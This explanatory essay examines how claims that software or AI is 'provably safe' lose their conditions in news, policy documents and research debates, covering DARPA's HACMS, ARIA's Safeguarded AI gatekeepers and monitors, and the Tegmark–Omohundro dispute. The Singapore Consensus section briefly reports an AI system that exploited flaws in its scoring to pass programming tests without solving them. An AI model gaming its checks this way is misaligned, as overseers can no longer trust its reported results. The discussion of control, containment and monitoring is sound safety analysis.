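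Accounts differ even on the size of the project. The news sites gave 180 million lines of proof, while the programmer Alperen Keles, linking to the same Anthropic report, gave a billion. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is optimistic about the field but thinks people mean many different things by "formally verified".

### The "hacker-proof" helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme in the 2010s called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. It aimed to build vehicles that attackers could not take over through their software.

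Researchers began with a hobbyist quadcopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, and divided the software on its mission computer into partitions, so that someone who broke into one could not reach the others. They then did the same for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. A team of professional hackers had broken into the original helicopter's computers and reached its flight controls. DARPA gave the hackers six weeks to attack the new version, and they failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it. The researchers repeated this test in flight with two test pilots on board.

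The camera test began with an attacker already inside one part of the software, so it tested the separation between partitions, which is the kind of property the proofs supported. DARPA says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay where they were. That guarantee depends on seL4 keeping the partitions separate, and so on the assumptions behind seL4's proof.

The headlines claimed much more. *Quanta Magazine* published Kevin Hartnett's 2016 article as "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed", and *Wired* republished it as "Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code". A year earlier, *New Scientist* had called seL4 an "unhackable kernel". "Hacker-proof" is especially confusing because "proof" can mean either a mathematical argument or complete resistance, as in "waterproof".

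DARPA's later summary, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, is no more careful than the headlines. It says that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it should not, "implies someone cannot hack it". This follows only if the specification rules out every kind of attack and the assumptions hold. For instance, an attacker can mislead an aircraft with false satellite-navigation signals without breaking into its software. The summary also says that formally developed software can be assessed with "the same certainty that mathematicians prove theorems", a phrase that Hartnett's article had used almost word for word. DARPA, which paid for the research, seems to have picked up the magazine's wording. Elsewhere in the summary, DARPA makes the more defensible claim that formal methods eliminate "virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities".

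The attack tests deserve more attention than they got in the headlines, because they check things that a proof assumes. Hackers can look for a way in through hardware, settings or unverified code. Their failure is good evidence that the assumptions were not easy to break, and it can be compared with the earlier success of the same kind of attack. That evidence is limited to what those hackers could do in the time they had.

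### Where exaggeration starts

Researchers have measured how often qualifications disappear from health news and who usually removes them, which these cases don't show. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared the strength of claims in 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 resulting news stories. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article. It looked at advice to readers, claims of cause and effect based on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals.

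| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the exaggerated news stories about cause and effect could have got their exaggeration from press releases. Take 100 such stories, and suppose that each release led to the same number of them. About 33 stories follow an exaggerated release, and 81% of those, or 27, exaggerate too. The other 67 follow a careful release, and 18% of those, or 12, exaggerate. So about 27 of the 39 exaggerated stories follow an exaggerated release. Since scientists usually approve the releases about their work, they share responsibility with journalists.

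The study was observational, so it can't establish that the press releases caused the exaggeration in news coverage. Some topics might tempt press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), by the same group, added releases from leading journals to the university sample, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. Releases with caveats got no less coverage, and the stories based on them were much more likely to contain caveats, with an odds ratio of 9.5 for claims about cause and effect. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of stories had a caveat when the release had none, the odds would be 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 9.5 gives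 odds of 0.5, or one story in three.

A randomised trial had less encouraging results. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with nine press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to four groups. The first group went out unchanged. For the second, they asked press officers to match the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence. The third got an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, and the fourth got both changes. They then analysed 2,257 news stories.

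Caveats appeared in 15% of stories from releases assigned a caveat and 10% of stories from the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because many releases went out without the assigned wording. When the team compared releases by what they contained, 20% of stories carried a caveat if the release had one, and almost none did if it didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence, because press officers and scientists had in effect chosen which releases to change. It still implies that when a release had a caveat, about four in five stories left it out.

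Changing the main claim worked better. When releases were again compared by their actual content, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the release did, against 32% if it did not. Neither change clearly reduced coverage. Of the releases assigned a statement about causality, 53% got into the news, against 56% of those not assigned one. Readers may not mind caveats either. In experiments that Bott and colleagues published in 2019, caveats in news stories made readers more cautious about the claims without making the stories less interesting.

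The Mobileye coverage fits these results, since the main claim in Intel's release included the condition about blame and many journalists kept it. But all of these results come from health and medical news, and nobody appears to have tested whether they apply to coverage of formal proofs. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Health journalists know that correlation is different from causation, and a word like "may" is enough to make a causal claim cautious. Few journalists have been trained to ask what a specification leaves out, and "may be secure" would not tell readers that a proof covers only one way of using a library.

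### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn about research from AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, asked ten language models to summarise scientific abstracts and articles, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim: dropping limits on who it applies to, restating a past result ("the drug worked in this trial") as a general fact ("the drug works"), and turning a description into a recommendation.

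Most of the models made broader claims than the original. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Claude models did best. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were almost five times as high for summaries written by models as for those written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

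The same shortening would turn "the program ends normally on every input below 64 MB" into "the program doesn't crash". But Peters and Chin-Yee did not study theorems, and much of their material was again medical. The models they tested are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026, and a trend towards worse summaries among models released up to early 2025 may not have continued. Researchers could easily repeat the test with papers on verified software, for example by counting how many of a theorem's listed assumptions each summary keeps.

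### When the news is that safety is impossible

Theorems about the limits of safety have assumptions too, and news coverage also tends to drop them. These theorems have the form "if these assumptions hold, no method of this kind can guarantee safety". Dropping the "if" turns them into the claim that AI can't be made safe.

On 9 June 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced a mathematical proof about AI security. In the headline, NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating, and in the summary line it said the proof extended the mathematician Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Neither line mentions a condition, although Gödel's 1931 theorem has several. It shows that any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some statement about numbers neither provable nor disprovable. In 1929 Mojżesz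 Presburger had shown that a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication has no such gaps. The water-tank proof needs only addition and comparison, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to it. Monitoring and updating a product after release is still sensible, because assumptions that held at first can stop holding.

Researchers sometimes leave the conditions out of their own titles. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) called a paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their argument assumes an AI that can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and a containment method that must always determine in advance whether the AI will do harm. The press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development went further, with the headline "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines". The theorem doesn't rule out containing an AI with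 a sealed computer or a limit on what it can do, though these may fail for other reasons.

In autumn 2026 a Ukrainian news site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been mathematically proven"). The article relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It first reports, roughly correctly, that no program can analyse arbitrary code and guarantee how it will behave. In the next sentence it drops the word "arbitrary", which the theorem depends on, and concludes that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely.

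No checker can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. If one existed, it could be used on a tank controller that runs any given program P in isolation and permanently opens the inlet if P ever finishes. That controller is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the checker would also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

The argument assumes a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. It also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Particular programs can still be proved safe, as with the original tank controller and Claude's 239 test programs. A checker may also answer "don't know", and engineers can refuse to install anything it doesn't approve. The theorem does rule out a tool that could give a correct verdict on every AI system companies might submit.

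The article's other argument has the same weakness. For the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a number of cities, it gives computing times of 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30. These figures assume that the computer tries every route, at about a billion a second. A method from 1962 that reuses the best partial routes needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. At a billion steps a second, it takes less than half a second for 20 cities and about 16 minutes for 30. The problem still gets much harder as cities are added, but the difficulty depends on the method. The article also argues that checking six safety settings with ten options each means analysing a million combinations. A proof need not check them one by one, just as the tank's invariant covers every run of the controller with a single argument.

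## What policy documents say proofs can deliver

Legislators and regulators may copy a policy document's wording into a rule, so omitting a condition from the document can do lasting damage. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers, company staff and officials, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which reports the result, states that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

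### What "given specified assumptions" leaves open

The sentence is correct. It describes a contract (A, G), and "100%" means that the chance of failure is zero if A holds. But Tegmark and colleagues don't state any assumptions alongside it, and without them a legislator can learn very little from the sentence.

Any property can be guaranteed 100% under some assumption. Someone who assumes that the tank never overflows can prove that it never overflows, because "if G then G" is always true. Nobody would submit that proof, but an assumption that sounds like engineering can make a proof just as empty. Suppose a supplier assumes that once the tank holds 95 litres, water never enters faster than it leaves. The level then can't pass 95 whatever the controller does, so the supplier could "prove" that a controller that does nothing is safe.

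The phrase therefore applies equally to safe and unsafe systems until someone writes the assumptions down. Once a legislator knows that the proof needs an accurate sensor, a working valve and no other source of water, they can ask who tests the sensor, how often, and who pays if rain gets in. They can't answer these questions from the 100% figure. In the bound P(H) ≤ ε + δ from the first section, that figure sets ε to zero but leaves δ, the chance that some condition fails, unknown.

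In the next paragraph, Tegmark and colleagues add that present methods can't give strong assurance about "frontier system behaviours", meaning the behaviour of the most advanced AI models. So the 100% guarantee isn't available for the systems that most worry policymakers. Quoting the first sentence without the second gives nearly the opposite impression.

A few pages earlier, they also discuss one of the most important conditions, but don't connect it to the guarantee. They warn that even a subtle mistake in a specification can lead to unacceptable results if a system pursues the literal wording. One AI system found flaws in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems.

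Their glossary defines verification as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, and the chapter on verification covers attempts to break a system as well as proofs. This usage is reasonable among engineers, but if a law borrowed the word "verified" from this document, a developer could comply with a written justification while the public might assume there was a proof.

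Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a second meeting. Its verification section no longer has the 100% sentence. The 2025 edition mentioned proving that code or containment measures "meet precise specifications", while the new one refers to "specific safety-related properties", which makes it harder to mistake one proved property for safety in general. It also states that the methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

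Their chapter on control contains a looser promise about a proposal in which an AI system that does not act autonomously would screen the actions of one that does. Some versions, they write, "could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified, with quantitative error bounds". The passage doesn't mention that such a guarantee would depend on how well the screening system models the world.

Both editions draw on the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and 33 governments backed its first edition. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains on its page *International AI safety report 2026* that the report gathers scientific evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations. It therefore doesn't ask governments to require proofs, though a British agency came closer to that idea.

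### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted to replace the usual way of deciding whether an AI system is safe to release. Evaluators normally put a finite set of questions to a model, estimate how often it gives unsafe answers, and approve it if the rate is low enough. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed a stronger test:

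for every C in I, P(unsafe behaviour, starting from C) ≤ p% ⇒ deploy the system

Here C is a set of starting conditions, I is an infinite family of them, and p is an agreed limit. For example, evaluators might use a thousand recorded days to test an AI that balances a power grid. A proof could cover every possible day on which demand stays below a stated limit and at most two power stations fail, but not a day on which three fail.

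Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, other AI models would search for a proof, and a simple program would check it. The specification might require less than a one in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

The thesis acknowledges that the proofs treat the world models as the truth about what can happen, so teams of people have to audit those models. While the system runs, monitors should look for signs that the real environment no longer matches the model. Dalrymple also warned that a specification might not take account of everyone it affects.

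The publicity was much less specific. On its launch page, ARIA promised guarantees of the kind "we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation". The page mentioned world models and proofs, but not that a guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Dalrymple repeated the comparison that November in an article by ARIA (2024). People trust airliners partly because of decades of inspections, maintenance and accident investigations, and a new proof about a new kind of system has no such record. The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024) described the aim as "a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result from a particular action". This description includes the probability but omits the family of starting conditions and the world model.

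One copy of version 1.1 of Dalrymple's thesis has the subtitle "constructing guaranteed safety", which describes a guaranteed result. Another copy of the thesis has "Constructing safety by design", which describes an approach.

In November 2025 the programme stopped choosing a team to receive £18 million for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for AI in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the agency had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than general chatbots, but progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

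Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in a new version of *Safeguarded AI* that the original programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now builds tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems. It will apply these tools to cybersecurity first, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has moved the programme into a research area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere" and is accepting cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis, according to its *Funded projects* page.

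Cybersecurity is an easier place to start. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall protecting connections between, for example, parts of a power grid. The firewall's world model has to describe computers and networks, which engineers understand much better than a whole grid with its weather and customers.

Ammann's thesis is also more explicit than the original about what must be trusted. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question. Yet ARIA's overview page for the same programme promises "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" without mentioning conditions.

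| Source | What it offers | Conditions beside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, launch page | Guarantees like those for nuclear power and aviation | None |
| ARIA, current overview | "Quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" | None |
| Tegmark and colleagues | A 100% guarantee | Mentioned, but not named |
| ARIA, page on funded projects | Proof that a controller "composed with a world model" meets its specification | World model and specification |
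| Dalrymple | A limit on the probability of harm | Starting conditions, world model and human audit |
| Ammann | Verified software and control systems | Specifications, assumptions, proof checker and match with the real system |

ARIA could fix its overview page by copying a few words from its own theses. The page on funded projects includes the qualification in just five words, "composed with a world model". Tegmark and colleagues had a harder task, because they were describing formal verification in general and each proof has its own assumptions. But they could have named the kinds of assumption that every proof about a real system needs, such as the assumption that its world model fits the world.

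### Making a proof a condition of deployment

Some advocates want safety guarantees to be compulsory. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and should then meet standards at least as strict. They would make developers responsible for demonstrating the guarantees for systems above some threshold of risk or capability. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, so they would presumably want a similar requirement.

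The original ARIA thesis described an international version of this, in which companies and countries would use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees and would check each other's proofs against agreed rules. Dalrymple used a simplified game-theoretic model to suggest that they might all find this worthwhile if the restricted period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

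Proofs have the advantage that rivals who distrust each other can run the same checking program and get the same answer. But the program checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It doesn't check whether the world model is right, so the rivals would have to negotiate that.

A law that asks only for a proof also gives suppliers a reason to assume too much. Suppose a supplier must prove, before selling a tank controller, that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. Each opening of the inlet adds at most 5 litres. One supplier assumes that the sensor is perfect, so its controller can open the inlet at any reading up to 95 litres. A more careful supplier assumes that the sensor may read up to 10 litres low. A reading of 85 could then mean that the tank holds 95, so its proof allows the controller to open the inlet only at readings up to 85.

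Both proofs are valid, and both products are legal. When the sensors are accurate, the careful supplier's controller stops filling the tank about 10 litres sooner, so its customers get less water for their money. If a sensor reads 10 litres low, only the other supplier's tank overflows.

In the earlier example of reactor software, a yes-or-no form gave suppliers a reason to leave out their assumptions. Here a supplier could publish every assumption and still gain by making convenient ones, because the law rewards having a proof regardless of its assumptions. Requiring suppliers to disclose their assumptions would let a regulator see the bad ones, but someone would still have to reject them.

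Dalrymple's test has the same weakness if developers choose the family I. A developer who leaves storms out of I has less to prove about the power grid. If I is empty, any AI system meets the condition "for every C in I", however dangerous it is. To address this, Dalrymple's thesis calls for people to audit the models, and for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each system may be deployed. Those safeguards matter as much as the proof. A law that adopted the phrase "quantitative safety guarantees" without them would let developers choose what their own proofs must cover.

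### Defence Standard 00-55

Britain has tried this type of rule for military software. According to Hansard (1989), a defence minister told Parliament in April 1989 that consultation would settle how far a planned standard for safety-critical software would make formal methods mandatory. The ministry's draft, issued the next month, required suppliers to specify and verify such software formally. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) recounts that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. The ministry went ahead and published Interim Defence Standard 00-55 in 1991, while the VIPER lawsuit was pending.

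Defence Standard 00-55 was an unusually strong commitment to formal methods. *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) noted that it made them compulsory in a large and influential British industry. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes how the standard became a forum for the "fears and aspirations" of people working on safety-critical software. The builders of SHOLIS, a computer system that advises a ship's crew on whether helicopters can operate safely, were the first to try to meet all of the standard's requirements. They had to write a formal specification, prove properties of both the specification and the code, and have independent specialists check the work.

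The UK Ministry of Defence was more careful than many later writers on AI in two respects. Its *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991) stated at the outset that the standard covered software development and "does not deal with the safety of the whole system". The ministry also accepted rigorous arguments, because full formal proofs take so much skilled work, but it counted them as a lower level of assurance, so a supplier couldn't present an argument as a proof. This distinction doesn't address the convenient assumptions in the tank example, because both suppliers there have formal proofs.

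The UK Ministry of Defence (1997) kept the requirement for formal methods in the full version of its standard. By then, the scope section explained that evidence about the software would contribute to the system's safety case, a structured argument that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

That broader approach soon replaced the requirement. In January 2005 the ministry revised a companion standard, 00-56. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that the revision stopped prescribing particular processes and asked suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. This gave them more flexibility, especially if they used commercial products. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, fourteen years after the interim version.

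The change has a good rationale. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on improving safety standards, argues that nobody has reliably shown that a particular method leads to a good product, because quality also depends on how well people apply it. When a supplier has to argue that a system is safe, a proof is one piece of evidence, and an assessor can ask why its assumptions are reasonable. If the rule only requires formal methods, the assessor may have no grounds to ask.

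Suppliers and buyers still wanted more concrete instructions. Jolliffe (2014) reports in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that the ministry had expected the revised 00-56 to provide guidance on software, but that such guidance proved "elusive" despite several attempts. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards, and the ministry decided to reissue it.

The new issue pointed suppliers to civil standards instead of simply restoring the old rule. One of these, IEC 61508, is the international standard for the safety of programmable electronic systems. It recommends formal methods for software at its highest safety level but does not require them. According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory in the standard.

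## The dispute over the phrase "provably safe AI"

The people who argue hardest for compulsory proofs are concerned with AI that is smarter than its supervisors. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue for such proofs as a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human experts at any task. Their best-known critics want wider use of formal verification but object to what the phrase "provably safe AI" leads people to expect.

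### The case for the phrase

Tegmark summarized the argument in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. Guardrails meant to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent system, or a person using one, because such an adversary will look for anything the designers missed. No adversary can break the laws of physics, so Tegmark wants proof in the sense of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", rather than in the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

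A person would write the specification, and a powerful AI would build a tool that meets it, along with a proof that it does. The tool and the proof might both be too long for anyone to read, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes only 350 lines of Python, so a person can read all of it. By checking the proof, people could use the tool even if they don't trust the AI that built it.

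If the AI can't write such a tool directly, Tegmark would train a neural network to do the task and use another AI to extract the method the network learned. He and Ziming Liu tried this by training a small network to add binary numbers and using an automated procedure to extract its algorithm as Python code. They then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code correctly adds any two numbers, including numbers the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition to prove the code against, unlike a task such as giving honest advice.

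Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect the equipment that an attacker would need. They discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage.

In the talk, Tegmark also proposed making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, just as a company can't sell a drug without knowing what share of patients will have bad side effects. But drug companies get those percentages from trials on patients, so the proposed law would accept much weaker evidence than a proof that physics rules the harm out.

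### What the claim assumes

A variation on the water tank example illustrates Tegmark's stronger sense of proof. Suppose the inlet draws from a sealed reservoir that holds 80 litres. The 100-litre tank then can't overflow even if a hostile superintelligence runs the controller, because the controller can't create water. Unlike the earlier proof, this one doesn't require an accurate sensor or a working valve, but it assumes that nobody refills the reservoir, connects a hose or drops a large object into the tank.

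If a proof relies on the conservation of water and assumes that nobody connects a hose, a clever adversary would persuade someone to connect one. The threat of an adversary therefore makes proof attractive but also makes its assumptions harder to defend. In the bound P(H) ≤ ε + δ, δ is the chance that some condition fails. Engineers can estimate δ for accidents from how often parts break, but that estimate is a poor guide to δ under attack. Memory cells, for instance, rarely change by accident, but row-hammer attackers learned to change them on purpose.

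For an AI system, the claim "impossible according to the laws of physics" depends on the same four kinds of condition as any other proof, and the world model has to stay accurate in every state an adversary could put the machine in. The claim also holds only if the adversary cannot cause the harm by bypassing the protected equipment.

Omohundro has stated the aim more carefully, as designing systems so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria". One such criterion is that the system never leaks its cryptographic keys. The proof doesn't cover adversaries outside the specified class or harms outside the specified criteria. When a commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs were potentially a huge problem. He also wrote that he had designs that "would guarantee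 peace and abundance for humanity", on the condition that all AIs operate under a single proven infrastructure. Meeting that condition would be much harder than writing the proof.

### Rules for the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody has produced a formal guarantee about the behaviour of any engineered system in the physical world. A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, so the lack of one suggests that such proofs are impractical.

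Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. If each failure had one cause, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

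Omohundro replied in a comment on the essay that physicists do have complete rules for everyday conditions. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, correctly predicts experiments at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. Another participant replied that nobody can calculate everyday events from those rules. For example, someone who knew quantum theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. Engineers use separate approximations for friction, optical fibre and semiconductors, fit them to measurements, and build in large margins for what they miss. A third participant defended Omohundro's physics but thought the sceptics were probably right about formal verification.

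So the rules may exist, but proofs about machines have to begin from approximations. Omohundro had a better reply, which was that people can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys

m x″ = −k x

where x is its distance from the resting point and x″ its acceleration. Its energy is E = ½ m v² + ½ k x², where v is its speed. The energy changes at the rate v (m x″ + k x), which is zero because the bracket is zero. The energy therefore stays constant, and since ½ m v² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 cm from rest. If nobody pushes it and the spring keeps its stiffness, that holds for a thousand years as well as for a minute.

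Critics in the discussion doubted that a neural network has any such neat quantity. Omohundro accepted that people probably can't predict an intelligent system's behaviour in detail and proposed constraining it from outside. Infrastructure would reject an AI's requests unless the AI attached a proof that each one obeyed the rules.

He also pointed to the world's five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries. Engineers could write their design rules in Lean, and an AI that designed a bridge could supply a certificate that the design follows them. The buyer would not have to trust the designer, but the certificate would prove only that the design follows the rules. People trust the rules to produce safe bridges because they have watched a great many bridges, and nobody has a comparable record for general-purpose AI.

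### Exact models and sound models

Dickson also argues that the worst AI threats are too complicated to model. Predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists also lack the data to start such a simulation. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

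Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point is that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model is sound if everything it implies about the system is true. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. If the model allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more, then anything proved safe in the model is also safe in reality. The tank's world model, for example, puts the inflow at "at most 5 litres" and leaves out how water swirls in the pipe.

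This is a good answer to the demand for simulated human bodies, but caution limits what a system can do. If engineers know only that each opening lets in at most 12 litres, the controller that opens the inlet at 90 litres could bring the level to 102, so they have to lower the threshold to 88. If one opening might let in 200 litres, the only provably safe controller never opens the inlet. A sound model that contains no information about most DNA sequences must treat those sequences as possibly deadly. A provably safe synthesizer would then make only sequences from an approved list, which would rule out most research on new ones.

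Ammann's own example shows that a simple model can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the ball's contact with the bat's soft rubber. The engineers approximated the contact with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. She would add monitors, like those in ARIA's original thesis, that switch to a cautious backup when events diverge from the model.

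The backup also helps with another of Dickson's objections, that any guarantees would hold only for short periods. In an arrangement that engineers call black-box simplex, a checker confirms before each of the main controller's actions that a simple backup could still recover afterwards, so nobody has to prove the main controller safe. For the tank, the backup keeps the inlet shut, so the checker can let any controller open the inlet at 95 litres or below. The method needs an accurate sensor and a safe backup action. Shutting the tank's valve is safe, but an aircraft can't simply stop in flight, and no backup can retract a dangerous recipe that an AI has already published.

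### DNA synthesis and over-claiming

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software testing library Hypothesis, argued that many papers in the field claim too much. The main example was Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesizers to formally verify that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

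A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the critics had attacked a version of provably safe AI that nobody proposed. The advocates' examples include synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", a much narrower promise than never making anything harmful. For a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the specification is a comparison between two strings of letters, and engineers could prove without any biology that a program refuses every match.

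The narrow promise to block listed sequences is feasible, but a harmful sequence that nobody has listed would still get through. Advocates have also promised more than this. Dickson quotes Dalrymple and colleagues proposing to show that the "risk of harmful applications" of a sequence stays below a conservative bound, which requires knowledge of biology. "Provably safe DNA synthesis" could describe either promise, and a listener would naturally assume the broader one.

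Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that anyone could prove much about a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a small model is far too big for the tools. The proofs would also have to follow the computer's rounded arithmetic exactly, because conclusions about ideal numbers might not apply to it. This objection applies to proofs about the network itself, but not to a checker that examines each action the network proposes, which is how Ammann describes guaranteed safe AI.

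Hatfield-Dodds raises a different problem with Tegmark's plan to extract algorithms from networks. He expects that ordinary software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will have to manage the remaining risks.

### Guarantees and estimates

According to Dickson, the advocates are promising failure rates of zero, when engineers can only estimate how often a real system will fail. Ammann calls this a false choice and lists several kinds of proof between certainty and guesswork. They look like this for a tank whose valve sometimes sticks:

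| Kind of proof | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A statement is true in the model | The inlet and the drain are never open together |
| Sound bound | A probability is no higher than a stated figure | The chance of an overflow this year is at most 1% |
| Convergence | A calculation approaches the right answer as the computer runs for longer | The current estimate is 1%, and it would eventually settle on the true figure |

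Her reply shows that a guarantee need not mean zero risk, and how much "provably safe" can cover. With only a proof of convergence, the 1% might be badly wrong when the system goes into use, because the calculation may have missed a whole way of failing. Ammann acknowledges that people can't fully trust such an estimate. A buyer who sees only the words "provably safe" can't tell which row of the table applies.

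### Matching the proof to the machine

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that anyone can check a proof without trusting its author. Dickson objects that a buyer also has to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesizer could contain a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect, and finding it might mean taking the machine apart. A user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything.

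Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a chatbot's provider first commits to a particular model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of it. Each response then comes with a short cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it, so neither the provider nor an intruder can secretly substitute a different one.

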